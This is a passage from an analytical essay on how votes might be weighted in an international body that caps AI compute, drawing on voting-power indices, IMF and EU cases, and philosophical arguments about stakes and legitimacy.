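| 80 votes and three members | 40, 20, 20, 20 | 50, 16.7, 16.7, 16.7 | 4 of 16 |
| One vote each, three needed | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 5 of 16 |

The indices differ because they assume different things about how members vote. The Banzhaf index treats every coalition as equally likely, as if each member tossed a separate coin. In a large body, coin tosses nearly always leave about half the members in favour, so broad agreement hardly ever occurs. The Shapley-Shubik index treats every order in which members could join a coalition as equally likely, so a coalition of nearly everyone is as likely as a coalition of half. This suits proposals that members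 judge by similar standards, since most members will then agree on which to support.

The two indices can differ widely when one large member faces many small ones. Petróczy gives the example of a body that decides by simple majority, where one member has 20 percent of the votes and small members share the rest equally. With 50 small members, the large one has 48 percent of the power by Banzhaf's measure and 25 percent by Shapley and Shubik's. With 300, the figures are 99.9 percent and 25 percent. Banzhaf's measure treats each member's vote as an independent coin toss, so the votes of 300 small members almost cancel out and the large member settles nearly every vote. They would not cancel out if the small members tended to agree, as states with little compute might well do when voting on a cap.

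### How much compute each country has

The shares in the four-member example are close to the real ones. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimates that in March 2025 the United States hosted around 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputers by performance, China around 15 percent, and the European Union roughly 5 percent, which leaves about 5 percent for everyone else. If a compute body used these shares as votes and decided by simple majority, the United States could decide every vote alone.

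These estimates would be a weak basis for a treaty. The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance, and adding a single system can noticeably change the distribution. Pilz and colleagues still consider the national shares robust after checking them against other data, but they are unsure whether one large shift was real or came from gaps in the data. China's share in the dataset rose from about 20 percent at the start of 2019 to about 40 percent at the start of 2022, and then fell. The performance of the leading company systems was also growing 2.7-fold a year, so the shares may have changed considerably since March 2025.

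Even with better data, governments could disagree about how to count compute. A data centre in one country may belong to a company from another and serve customers in a third. American systems in the dataset had almost five times the compute of Chinese ones when measured by performance in 16-bit calculations, but nearly eight times as much when measured in H100-equivalents, which give less credit to chips without 8-bit arithmetic. Negotiators would have to choose one of these measures, and each government would know which one gave it more votes.

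They could also agree on every share but disagree about the threshold, the number of votes needed to pass a proposal. In the next table, the votes stay at 75, 15, 5 and 5, and only the threshold changes.

| Votes needed | A's Banzhaf share (%) | B's | C's | D's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 75 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 76 to 80 | 70 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 81 to 85 | 50 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| 86 to 90 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
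| 91 to 95 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 96 to 100 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Raising the threshold from 80 to 81 triples B's power. At 86, C and D lose all their power, because A and B must both agree and need nobody else. If A is the United States and B is China, a threshold of 80 gives China no more power than the EU, while 86 gives the two countries joint control. C and D are better off at 80 than at 90, even though small members often ask for higher thresholds as protection.

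### The threshold at the IMF

In a body with many members, these jumps are smaller, but power can still depend heavily on the threshold. The best-studied case is the IMF's Board of Governors, where each member country has one governor. Each country has the same number of basic votes, plus one vote for every 100,000 Special Drawing Rights (the IMF's unit of account) in its quota. Most decisions need half the votes, and some important ones need 85 percent.

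In *Computing the Power Distribution in the IMF*, Kurz (2016) published what he believed to be the first exact voting-power results for the IMF's full board. Its 188 members at the time could form about 4 × 10⁵⁶ coalitions, far too many to check one by one. His method instead counts how many coalitions have each possible vote total. It adds members one at a time: for every existing coalition with x − w votes, a new member with w votes creates another with x votes. An ordinary laptop computed all the Banzhaf indices this way in less than three seconds and the Shapley-Shubik indices in less than seven minutes, so negotiators could test any proposed voting rule within minutes.

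Petróczy has repeated the Banzhaf calculation for the current 191 members.

| Member | Share of votes (%) | Banzhaf share at a 50% threshold (%) | Banzhaf share at an 85% threshold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.5 | 23.3 | 2.9 |
| Japan | 6.1 | 5.5 | 2.9 |
| China | 6.1 | 5.5 | 2.9 |
| Germany | 5.3 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| India | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Brazil | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| Iceland | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

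At a simple majority, the United States has considerably more power than its share of votes, and the other large members have slightly less than theirs. At 85 percent, its power appears to equal Germany's, even though the United States can veto such decisions alone and Germany cannot. This is because the index assumes that members vote at random. The few coalitions that reach 85 percent this way nearly always do so narrowly, so they would fall short without Germany as surely as without the United States. The index gives almost no weight to cases where nearly everyone agrees and one large member does not, which is when a veto matters most.

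Kurz's count shows that the assumption of random voting is unrealistic. With the votes members held in early 2016, only about one coalition in 87,000 reached 85 percent. If governors voted at random, the IMF would almost never pass anything at that threshold, yet in December 2023 they approved a general increase in quotas, which required it. The Shapley-Shubik index works better at this threshold. Using the 2015 votes, Kurz found that it gave the United States 18.9 percent of the power and Japan 6.5 percent, whereas Banzhaf's index gave each 2.9 percent.

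Petróczy nevertheless relies on Banzhaf's index alone. She cites the economist Dennis Leech, who found that the Shapley-Shubik index tends to underestimate the largest member's influence in bodies with a few big shareholders and many small ones. That may be a good reason when decisions require a simple majority, but it is hard to accept when they require 85 percent of the votes. Kurz's advice to compute several indices seems safer.

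Power can also change faster than votes. Kurz's 2016 figures date from when the United States had paid for its quota increase and many other members had not. Its share of the votes had briefly risen from 16.7 to 23.3 percent, and its Banzhaf share at a simple majority from 24 to 45 percent. Votes and power can even move in opposite directions, so a government that bargains only for a larger share of the votes may end up with less power. Petróczy cites a 1980 study by Jacob Dreyer and Andrew Schotter of a proposed change to the IMF's votes, under which 38 countries would have lost votes but gained power by Banzhaf's measure.

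To bring power closer to vote share, Petróczy proposes changing the threshold and leaving the votes as they are. She compared vote shares with Banzhaf shares at thresholds from 50 to 87 percent and found the closest match at 58 or 59 percent, depending on the measure of difference. At 58 percent, the United States has 16.9 percent of the power, and no member's power differs from its vote share by more than about 3 percent of that share. But proposals are harder to pass at this threshold, where 26 percent of coalitions can pass one, compared with about half at a simple majority.

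This result is useful to a body whose members accept the distribution of votes, but many IMF members do not. Petróczy also argues that thresholds are generally easier to change than votes. But the IMF's founding articles set the general rule of a simple majority, so changing it would require the United States to agree to reduce its own power.

The best threshold depends on how votes are distributed, so 58 percent will not suit every body. Petróczy quotes a formula from a 2009 workshop paper by Olga Ruff, which estimates the best threshold as half of 1 + √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²), where the w's are the members' vote shares. For the IMF it gives 61 percent, close to Petróczy's own answer. For the four-member compute body it gives 88 percent, at which A and B share all the power and C and D have none. The formula works best when no member has a large share of the votes, but some members have large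 shares of compute.

Matching power to population is also harder in small bodies, because only a few distributions of power are possible. *Fair Representation and a Linear Shapley Rule* (Kurz, Maaser and Napel, 2016) considers four members with 42, 25, 24 and 9 percent of the population. If they vote in these proportions by simple majority, their Shapley-Shubik shares are 50, 16.7, 16.7 and 16.7 percent. Votes of 40, 25, 25 and 10 give shares of 41.7, 25, 25 and 8.3 percent, which are much closer to the populations. The smallest member's power halves in this case, even though its votes rise from 9 to 10.

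### Equal influence for every citizen

All these calculations start with a given allocation of votes and measure how much power it gives each member. In 1946, with the new United Nations in mind, Penrose asked how much power each country should have if every citizen is to have the same influence on the assembly's decisions.

His answer comes from working out how often a single citizen's vote matters. Suppose a country has n citizens, where n is an odd number, and its delegate votes as the majority of them wish. One citizen decides the delegate's vote only if all the others split evenly. If each citizen is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of everyone else, the probability of an even split among the other 2k citizens (where 2k = n − 1) is

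(2k)! / (k! × k! × 2²ᵏ) ≈ √(2 / πn)

The probability that a citizen decides her delegate's vote is about 1 in 1,250 in a country of a million people and about 1 in 12,500 in a country of 100 million. The larger country has 100 times the population, but each of its citizens has a tenth of the influence at home that a citizen of the smaller one has. A citizen decides the assembly's vote only if she decides her delegate's vote and her delegate decides the assembly's, so her total influence is the product of the two probabilities. This product is the same in every country only if each country's Banzhaf power is proportional to the square root of its population.

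Penrose's square-root rule falls between equal votes and votes by population. India has about 140,000 times as many people as Tuvalu, and under the rule it would have about 370 times as much power. In 2005, China had 20 percent of the world's people and the United States had 4.6 percent. In a world assembly with square-root weights based on those populations, China would have had 5 percent of the votes and the United States 2.4 percent. Compute isn't part of the calculation, because the rule is meant to give people equal influence rather than to reflect what their countries own.

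Penrose's rule specifies how much power countries should have, but treaties assign votes. To make the two agree in the Council of the European Union, the physicist Karol Życzkowski and the mathematician Wojciech Słomczyński (2004), in *Voting in the European Union*, proposed giving each country votes in proportion to the square root of its population and setting the threshold at 62 percent. At about that level, the power of each of the 25 member states nearly equalled its share of the votes. The press named the plan the Jagiellonian compromise, after their university in Kraków. According to *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011), the plan would give the largest countries more power than the EU's Treaty of Nice did, but less than its successor, the Treaty of Lisbon.

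Słomczyński and Życzkowski (2006), in *Penrose voting system and optimal quota*, compared their square-root plan for 27 member states with the double majority that governments had agreed in 2004. Under their plan, Germany would have had 9.5 percent of the power instead of 11.9, Poland 6.5 instead of 5.9, and Malta 0.7 instead of 1.6. A double majority favours the largest countries when it counts people and the smallest when it counts states, at the expense of those in between. Poland argued for the square root at the EU's summit in June 2007, but the other governments kept the double majority. Kirsch and Langner (2008), in *Invariably Suboptimal*, found that even with the best thresholds, the Nice and Lisbon systems would remain far from satisfying Penrose's rule.

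The main objection to Penrose's rule is that citizens of the same country do not form their opinions independently. They read the same newspapers, live under the same government and often share economic interests. If a million people voted by tossing coins, the yes share would fall between 49.9 and 50.1 percent about 95 times in 100, but real votes are seldom that close. In 2004, Andrew Gelman, Jonathan Katz and Joseph Bafumi examined a range of elections and concluded that weights should be proportional to population raised to the power of about 0.9, rather than 0.5, the square root. This would give India more than 40,000 times Tuvalu's weight.

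Kurz, Maaser and Napel replace the yes-or-no vote with a choice along a line, which fits a decision such as where to set a limit on training compute. Each citizen has a preferred point, and part of that preference is shared by everyone in the country. The delegate takes the position of the country's median citizen, who has as many compatriots on one side as on the other. In a country of n citizens, each has a 1 in n chance of being the median. To offset this, a country's power must be proportional to its population, not to the square root of its population. The Shapley-Shubik index is the measure of power that fits the model. Even moderate similarity within countries is enough for this result, because individual differences almost cancel out in a population of millions.

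This model seems more realistic for an assembly of nations, but Kurz and colleagues acknowledge that whoever writes a constitution may have reasons to ignore current differences between countries, in which case the square-root rule could still be right. Both rules also assume that delegates follow their citizens' views, which need not be true under unelected governments.

### Alliances, agendas and the option to leave

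Słomczyński and Życzkowski describe their approach as normative rather than descriptive. It measures the power that the voting rule alone gives a member, before anyone knows what will be proposed or who will side with whom. This is a sensible way to judge a rule that may last for decades. But the founders of a compute body would know a good deal about one another's alliances, which could easily matter more than the weights.

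In the four-member body with a threshold of 80, suppose C always votes with A. Together they have exactly 80 votes, so they decide everything, and B and D have no power. If B, C and D always vote together, A can pass nothing without them, and each side has half the power by Banzhaf's measure. When all four members voted independently, B, C and D had only 30 percent of the power between them.

Researchers have tried to build alliances into the indices, with mixed results. Petróczy describes a 2008 study in which Fuad Aleskerov and colleagues used regional and political ties to estimate which IMF members were likely to side with each other. At a threshold of 85 percent, they calculated that the group of countries represented by the Netherlands had more power than the United States. This is hard to believe, since the United States has a veto, and it suggests that the results depend heavily on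 how researchers model the ties.

The indices also treat the proposal as fixed, although drafting it may give a member more influence than voting on it. A member that writes the text of a compute cap can choose the version it likes best among those that would pass. When there are more than two options, the procedure for choosing among them also matters. Petróczy also reviews 2020 simulations by Alexander Mayer and Stefan Napel of how the IMF's executive directors might pick a managing director from three candidates. With the same voting weights under every procedure, the United States did best when the candidate with the most votes won. The other directors did better with a runoff or a series of head-to-head votes.

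Finally, an outvoted member can leave. With one vote each and a threshold of three, B, C and D can pass a cap that A opposes, and both indices give all four members equal power. But if A then leaves, the cap covers only 25 percent of the compute, whereas if D leaves, it still covers 95 percent. The others therefore have little reason to give way to D before the vote but good reason to give way to A, unless leaving would deprive A of something that only they can supply, such as chips or customers.

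## Whether votes should follow stakes

A state that wins extra votes by threatening to leave has not shown that it ought to have them, even though the other members may have good reason to agree. The main moral argument for unequal votes starts from the idea that people should have a say in a decision in proportion to how much it affects them. AI rules affect some countries more than others, so on this view votes should follow a measure of that difference, if one exists.

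It is plausible that a fair say should reflect a country's stakes, and countries clearly have different stakes in AI. But those stakes are hard to measure, because each measure negotiators could write into a treaty leaves out something that matters a great deal to somebody.

### The case for proportional votes

In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), the philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey argue that power in any decision should be proportional to individual stakes. A person's stake is the difference the decision makes to her interests, meaning how well her life goes and not just how much money she has. Feeling strongly about an issue does not increase her stake.

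Proponents of matching votes to stakes think people already accept this principle in many places. Towns settle local matters without a national vote, individuals decide for themselves what to believe and where to live, and shareholders vote in proportion to their shares. In a national election each citizen has one vote, which fits the principle because citizens have roughly equal stakes in who governs them.

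Part of the justification for matching votes to stakes is respect. If everyone has an equal vote on something that matters greatly to a few people and hardly at all to the rest, the few have to live with the choices of people who barely care. Another part is autonomy, since people control more of their own lives when they have more power over the decisions that affect them most.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey also prove a small theorem. Suppose a rule would cost three people one unit of wellbeing each and give two others five units each. With equal votes it fails by three to two. If votes match stakes it passes by ten to three, and total wellbeing rises by seven units. In general, person i's weight in a choice between options x and y is

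wᵢ = |f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y))|

where Iᵢ(x) is how well off she would be under x, and f is a function that can give priority to people who are badly off. If everyone votes in her own interest, x wins when the weights of those who prefer x add up to more than the weights of those who prefer y. This is the same as saying that

Σ f(Iᵢ(x)) > Σ f(Iᵢ(y))

so the vote always selects the option with the higher total.

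The choice of f can greatly change the relative weights. If f is the square root of income in thousands of dollars, a worker whose income falls from $9,000 to $4,000 has the same weight as an investor whose income rises from $10 million to about $10.2 million, because both square roots change by one. If every dollar counted equally, the investor would have about 40 times the worker's weight. Data cannot show which function is right, because that depends on how much priority the worse off should have.

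Some philosophers, known as *relational egalitarians*, think equality is mainly about how people relate to one another. They object to unequal votes even where stakes differ, because they worry that a person with two votes has a kind of authority over a person with one. *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* quotes the philosopher Niko Kolodny's view that "if a procedure gives anyone a say, it should give everyone an equal say", but argues that unequal votes can be compatible with equal relations when stakes differ. This seems right if the weights change with each decision, since someone with few votes on one decision may have many on another. A treaty that gave the same countries the most votes on every decision would look much more like the hierarchy relational egalitarians fear.

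Supporters of proportional votes also disagree about how to set the weights. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, think Brighouse and Fleurbaey's method faces serious objections. They prefer to weight each person's vote only by how much the decision affects her.

In a small body, a member's share of the votes may also differ greatly from its power. Brighouse and Fleurbaey acknowledge this, but reply that their theorem requires votes, not power, to be proportional to stakes. In the four-member compute body, A has 75 percent of the votes and decides everything by simple majority. If A also had three quarters of the total stake, letting it decide alone would produce the highest total wellbeing. But B, C and D would have no power, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey say that everyone with a stake should have some. Their argument from total wellbeing therefore supports giving A control,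 while their arguments from respect and autonomy count against it. They suggest treating the principle as a general guideline, which is sensible but does not tell negotiators how to resolve this conflict.

### How stakes in AI rules differ

Brighouse and Fleurbaey write about the stakes of individuals, whereas in an international body one government votes for millions of people. The simplest way to work out a country's stake is to add up the stakes of everyone in it. This gives populous countries a lot of weight unless the decision affects each person there only slightly.

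Adding up everyone's stakes gives a country too much weight when its people want different things. Suppose a compute cap would bring a country's workers benefits worth 60 units and its companies losses worth 50. The stakes add up to 110, but the country's net gain is only 10, so its government should have a weight of 10 if the vote is to select the option with the higher total net benefit. A country deeply divided over AI would then have few votes, even if the decision would change many lives there.

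For a voluntary standard such as ISO/IEC 23894, stakes are usually modest and not worth the effort of measuring, so equal votes are a reasonable default. The stakes in a compute rule are much larger, but people disagree about who has them. Some researchers believe that superintelligent AI could kill everyone. If they are right, a cap on compute protects each person's life, so individual stakes are roughly equal and votes should follow population. If the danger is remote, a cap is mostly a cost to AI companies and their customers, and the largest stakes are in the United States and China.

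If votes followed stakes, members would have to agree on how dangerous AI is before they could distribute the votes for deciding what to do about it. Brighouse and Fleurbaey consider a similar objection, that anyone able to measure stakes would already know the best decision and would not need a vote. They reply that stakes show how much a decision matters to people, not which option they prefer. This reply works for a village choosing where to build a road, since everyone can see who lives nearby, but not for a compute cap, where members disagree mainly about how much the decision matters.

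The theorem also requires a new set of weights for every pair of options. A country whose only AI company trains models with 5 × 10^23 FLOP may care a lot whether the limit is 10^23 or 10^24, but hardly at all whether it is 10^25 or 10^26. A treaty is unlikely to have weights recalculated each time someone proposes an amendment, and if the weights are fixed, the best option may lose.

Almost every country has some stake in AI, whatever the right voting weights are. But excluding a country gives it a weight of zero, and this has been common in AI governance. The United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of an expert advisory body, examined seven initiatives outside the UN: the AI principles of the OECD and the G20, the drafting group for the Council of Europe's AI convention, a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, a G7 ministerial statement, and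 the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. It found that 118 countries took part in none of them. Seven countries took part in all: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

| UN regional group | Countries that took part in none of the seven |
|---|---|
| Western European and others | 0 of 29 |
| Eastern European | 1 of 23 |
| Latin American and Caribbean | 25 of 33 |
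| Asia and the Pacific | 44 of 54 |
| African | 48 of 54 |

The choice of initiatives affects these numbers. The advisory body left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions, all of which were open to nearly every state. It also did not count a country as taking part just because the European Union or the African Union did. Because one of the seven initiatives was a G7 statement, only G7 members could have a full score. Some of the absent countries have AI industries. Draft slides from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, place nine of them among the top 60 AI nations.

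Still, the figures show that equal voting within a small group can be very unequal for everyone outside it. A country with 1 percent of the votes in a worldwide body may have more say than it had when the G7 decided without it, but only if its 1 percent can ever change a result, which is impossible under some thresholds.

### Five measures of stake

Negotiators need a number that they can look up or calculate. The table compares five candidates.

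| Measure | Whose stake it captures | What it leaves out | How a state could increase its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute owned | Companies and governments that would have to obey a cap | Customers abroad, people at risk from accidents, countries that plan to build data centres later | Buying chips before the count, or claiming those its companies run abroad |
| Money contributed | Taxpayers who fund the body | People whose governments cannot afford to pay much | Paying more, or pledging money and delivering it late |
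| Market size | Consumers, and the companies that sell to them | People too poor to buy much | Changing how it calculates national income |
| Population | Everyone, equally | Differences in how much a rule affects each person | Inflating its census |
| Exposure to harm | Workers AI might replace, people at risk from attacks or accidents | People who would lose from the rule itself | Exaggerating forecasts, or neglecting its own defences |

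*Compute* is the best guide to who would bear the burden of obeying a cap, but basing votes on it would reward states for accumulating what the body was created to restrain. It would also mean that if a cap froze the number of large data centres, a country that had none could lose its chance of an AI industry without having had a vote.

Critics of weighting votes by compute tend to miss that it would give states a reason to declare their chips, since only declared chips would earn votes. Inspectors could then check those chips. If votes followed population, a state could hide a data centre without losing any. The incentive is probably weak, though, because a government planning a secret training run would hardly mind giving up a few votes.

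*Money contributed* is easy to measure, but it doesn't show how much the organisation's rules affect each member. For example, the annual budget of an agency that inspected data centres might be small compared with the value of the chips inside them.

*Market size* is more plausible for standards. A standard affects people who buy products built to it and companies that want to sell to them, so a country with many customers has a large stake even if it makes no AI of its own. Most negotiators would use gross domestic product (GDP) as the measure, but statisticians revise GDP figures as their methods change. When Nigeria updated its calculation in 2014, its reported GDP rose by 89 percent. Poorer countries' economies also look bigger when economists adjust for their lower prices, so the choice between adjusted and unadjusted figures would shift votes.

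*Population* fits decisions that affect everyone to a similar degree, such as how to avoid a worldwide catastrophe, but it fits poorly for deciding how often to inspect data centres that most countries do not have. Brighouse and Fleurbaey also hold that the votes of people who cannot represent themselves, such as future generations, should go to whoever is most likely to take proper account of their interests. Votes cast by unelected governments are hard to reconcile with that rule.

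*Exposure to harm* comes closest to what Brighouse and Fleurbaey mean by a stake, at least for people whom a rule is meant to protect, but it is the hardest of the five to measure. Members would have to decide which harms count. If the harm is unemployment, exposure may be highest in rich countries, where more people work in offices. IMF staff estimated in January 2024 that AI could affect about 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies and 26 percent in low-income countries. But some of those workers would become more productive and keep their jobs, and a worker who lost her job in a poor country would usually have less to fall back on. If the harm is cyberattacks, a government that neglected its defences would be more exposed and so would gain votes.

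Since no single measure is good enough, several proposals combine them. The IMF's formula for calculating members' quotas, which Forethought reproduces, is the best-known example already in use:

(0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

Each quantity is a country's share of the world total. GDP is a blend of 60 percent unadjusted and 40 percent price-adjusted figures, openness reflects trade and other cross-border payments, and variability reflects how much a country's foreign income and capital flows fluctuate. GDP and reserves indicate how much a country could lend, while variability indicates how likely it is to need a loan, so the formula gives weight to both kinds of stake. The exponent slightly reduces the largest shares, so a country that scores 100 times as high as another gets a result about 79 times as large. But the coefficients came out of negotiation,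 and governments that disagree about whose stake matters can argue about the coefficients instead.

The American geographer Joseph Schwartzberg proposed a simpler combination for the UN General Assembly. In the updated version of his formula in *Voting Shares in a Reformed General Assembly*, a country's vote is the average of its shares of world population, world GDP and UN membership. Schwartzberg (2004) objected that equal votes ignored payments as well as population, since a state that paid the minimum 0.001 percent of the UN budget had the same vote as the United States. He wanted the Assembly to make binding decisions in limited areas, with votes that better reflected the realities of power.

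Australia, with 0.33 percent of the world's people and 1.33 percent of its GDP, would have 0.73 percent of the votes. Afghanistan has more people but would have less than half as many votes, 0.34 percent. Equal voting gives every country about 0.52 percent, so Afghanistan's share would fall by about a third because its economy is so small, even though the reform is partly based on population. Andorra's share would fall to 0.17 percent, nearly all of it from the portion that every member receives.

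Some campaigners have suggested a similar combination for AI. Guerreschi's *Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI* describes a 2024 plan for an assembly to negotiate an AI treaty, with votes initially based on population and GDP. Guerreschi justifies this partly by the large differences in power between states, and partly by the fact that three billion people cannot read or have no internet access, though these people can also lose their jobs to AI. The second reason resembles John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject that proposal because education gives nobody a right to represent other people's interests.

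### A populous country with little compute

Three imaginary countries must decide by simple majority whether to tax the largest training runs and spend the money on workers who lose their jobs, wherever they live. X has 200 million people and hardly any data centres, but 30 million of its workers do jobs that AI could take over. Y has 60 million people, 15 million of them in such jobs, and most of the compute. Z has 40 million people, 5 million of them in such jobs, and a medium-sized AI industry.

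| Votes based on | X (%) | Y (%) | Z (%) | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 1 | 80 | 19 | Y alone |
| GDP | 10 | 60 | 30 | Y alone |
| Population | 67 | 20 | 13 | X alone |
| Workers in jobs AI could take over | 60 | 30 | 10 | X alone |
| Schwartzberg's formula | 37 | 38 | 26 | Any two |

If votes follow compute, a country with no compute has no vote on whether its workers get help, even if it has the most workers at risk. Defenders of compute-based votes could reply that the tax would fall mainly on the country with the most compute. But on Brighouse and Fleurbaey's definition, losing a livelihood is likely to be a far larger stake than making somewhat less profit, especially for someone with no savings. Defending compute-based votes by appealing to stakes therefore counts the stakes of compute owners and leaves out those of workers.

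Weighting votes by population or by exposed workers treats X better, but a single country would still decide everything. Y would have no power over a tax on its own industry, and the 15 million workers in Y who might lose their jobs would also depend on X's government.

Schwartzberg's formula avoids this because any two of the three countries can pass or block the tax. All three therefore have equal power, even though the formula takes account of population, money and membership. One vote each, the rule it was meant to replace, would give the same result here.

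It is also unclear which way X would vote. Cheap AI could give its people better medical advice and schooling even as it threatens their jobs, so the government might want more training runs. Other members can infer from the number of exposed workers that AI matters a great deal in X, but not what people there want or whether their government will act on those wishes.

### Votes for those who pay or comply

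A separate argument for unequal votes is that those who pay for a body, or have to carry out its rules, should decide what it does. This would favour the United States and China whether or not they had the largest stakes overall.

The argument that votes should follow financial contributions has some force for budget decisions. Taxpayers who fund an organisation have an interest in preventing waste, and their government is more likely to watch the accounts if it can vote on them. The argument is much weaker for decisions about rules, which may affect people who pay nothing.

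Weighting votes by financial contributions also rewards countries for being rich. Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that earlier voting systems excluded people without property, partly because only taxpayers were thought to have a stake in political decisions. Few people would defend that now. If anything, priority for the worse off would give poor people more votes, although Brighouse and Fleurbaey doubt that basing votes on wealth would be a good remedy for inequality. If contributions were measured as a share of national income, a poor country and a rich one that each paid a thousandth of their income would have the same number of votes, and the argument for weighting votes by payment would come close to supporting equal votes.

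Votes may also stop matching payments over time. At the World Bank, votes follow share ownership, and shares roughly matched members' contributions when the bank began. Forethought quotes a criticism that some large shareholders, especially the United States, now have more influence than their current costs justify.

The argument from compliance is stronger, since a state that has to shut down data centres has a real stake. Whether this should earn it votes depends on what it would have to stop doing. A factory owner who dumps waste in a river would lose money if the town made him stop, but hardly anyone would give him extra votes over it. Brighouse and Fleurbaey similarly limit people's control over their own activities when those activities harm others. If large training runs endanger people abroad, the state is in much the same position as the factory owner. If the runs are harmless, a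 cap is more like telling a homeowner what colour to paint her house, and the state has a better claim to extra votes.

A related claim is that states with AI industries should have more votes because they understand the technology better. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that experts should influence decisions by persuading people, since knowing how something works does not give anyone the right to decide for others. A compute body could follow this advice by letting engineers speak but not vote.

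Brighouse and Fleurbaey's account of power could count against giving votes to the states with the most compute. They accept influence that comes from good arguments, but they count influence that comes from threats and bribes as part of a person's power. A state that can threaten to wreck an agreement by leaving therefore has power before it gets any votes. If total power should match stakes, that state should have fewer formal votes to compensate. Brighouse and Fleurbaey admit that they know of no practical way to make this adjustment. They would rather prevent illegitimate influence and apply the principle to formal votes alone, but no international body can prevent the United States from threatening to leave.

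### Whether a weighted body could be legitimate

A weighted AI body might be entitled to make rules even if no formula gives everyone the right number of votes. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) argue that an institution can be legitimate without being fully just. They reason that people disagree too much about justice to support only the institutions they consider just, and that there would be little progress towards justice without institutions.

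They reject state consent as a test of legitimacy because a government that abuses its own citizens has no legitimacy to pass on. They also reject worldwide democracy, which would need a free press, an active civil society and a sense of common political life at the global level, none of which exists to the necessary degree. Their own standard has several parts, most of which they treat as presumptions rather than strict requirements. The more of them an institution satisfies, and the more fully, the stronger its claim to legitimacy.

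Ongoing consent of democratic states means that democracies that respect their citizens' rights should continue to accept the institution, although a few may stay out. It does not require equal votes. But Buchanan and Keohane doubt that weak countries, which would suffer by staying out, join the World Trade Organization freely in any meaningful sense. They also suggest that members might periodically reaffirm the founding treaty, which would give states with few votes a regular chance to object.

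Minimal moral acceptability requires that an institution not persist in violating basic human rights, such as the rights to physical security and subsistence. Unequal votes do not violate these rights. Buchanan and Keohane acknowledge that this criterion does not answer the complaint that rich countries dominate institutions unfairly.

The criterion of *comparative benefit* requires the institution to provide something valuable that people could not otherwise get, and its legitimacy comes into question if a feasible alternative would do significantly better. This criterion provides the best argument for a weighted compute body. If the United States and China would accept a cap only with extra votes, the realistic alternative may be no cap. Buchanan and Keohane add that weak states generally have less to fear from powerful states inside an institution than from the same states acting outside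 it. But the other states would gain very little from the body unless the powerful states then voted to limit themselves.

*Integrity.* An institution loses legitimacy if its conduct differs grossly from its stated rules and goals. Buchanan and Keohane cite the political scientist Randall Stone's finding that in the 1990s the IMF enforced its loan conditions less strictly on countries with rich and powerful patrons. A compute body could fail similarly if it fined small states for exceeding the cap but overlooked violations by the largest. Buchanan and Keohane also say that an institution is presumptively illegitimate if its own procedures predictably undermine its purpose. A compute body might fail this test if it gave a veto to the state whose training runs most need limiting.

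*Openness to criticism.* Outsiders must be able to get reliable information about the institution and challenge its goals, including whom it should answer to. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds such information to a used-car seller who will not let a mechanic inspect the car. Compute-based votes would be hard to reconcile with this requirement, because governments and companies keep much of the data about their chips secret. Population figures would be easier to check. Whatever the measure, members would have to be willing to reconsider it, since the distribution of votes largely determines whom the body answers to.

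By this standard, a weighted AI body could be legitimate, but accountability to its largest members would not be enough. Buchanan and Keohane say the World Bank has long been highly accountable, but mainly to its biggest donors, and that this may have helped preserve its defects.

### What people will accept

A body may have the right to rule even if nobody believes it does. Several surveys have examined how voting rules and other features affect people's views of international organisations.

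The most relevant experiment is by Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*. Between September and November 2016, YouGov surveyed about 5,700 people online in four countries: Germany (1,586), the United States (1,393), South Africa (1,384) and the Philippines (1,358). Respondents were randomly assigned to a control group or to groups that read a short positive statement about an organisation, for example that it holds its meetings in public. Everyone then rated their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10. The study covered the UN's work on military conflict and climate change, and the IMF.

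| Quality described in the statement | Increase in confidence (points) |
|---|---|
| Supports democracy within countries | 0.53 |
| Makes decisions efficiently | 0.46 |
| Makes decisions openly | 0.43 |
| Distributes benefits equally | 0.38 |
| Solves problems effectively | 0.37 |
| Gives members an equal say | 0.26 |

All six effects were statistically significant when the researchers combined the results for the three areas. An equal say had the smallest effect, and it was not significant in any area on its own, including the IMF, where votes are unequal. The test for each area used fewer answers, so a small effect could easily have gone undetected.

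These results suggest that equal voting matters to the public, but perhaps not very much. They don't show that people would accept votes based on stakes, because the study compared a statement about an equal say with no information, not with a statement about another voting rule. Dellmuth and colleagues also expect their method to understate real effects, since people respond less to good news than to bad and each person read only one statement about each organisation. Telling people that a rival country has 40 percent of the votes might change their confidence much more. In line with this, Dellmuth and colleagues cite research by the political scientist Tana Johnson, who found that organisations lose perceived legitimacy when they give major states a special say.

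*Public opinion on institutional designs for the United Nations*, by Ghassim, Koenig-Archibugi and Cabrera, reports a 2019 online survey of 7,610 people in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States. Each respondent chose between imaginary versions of the UN that differed in nine respects, including the distribution of votes, veto rights and the share of votes needed for a decision. Because the features varied separately, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

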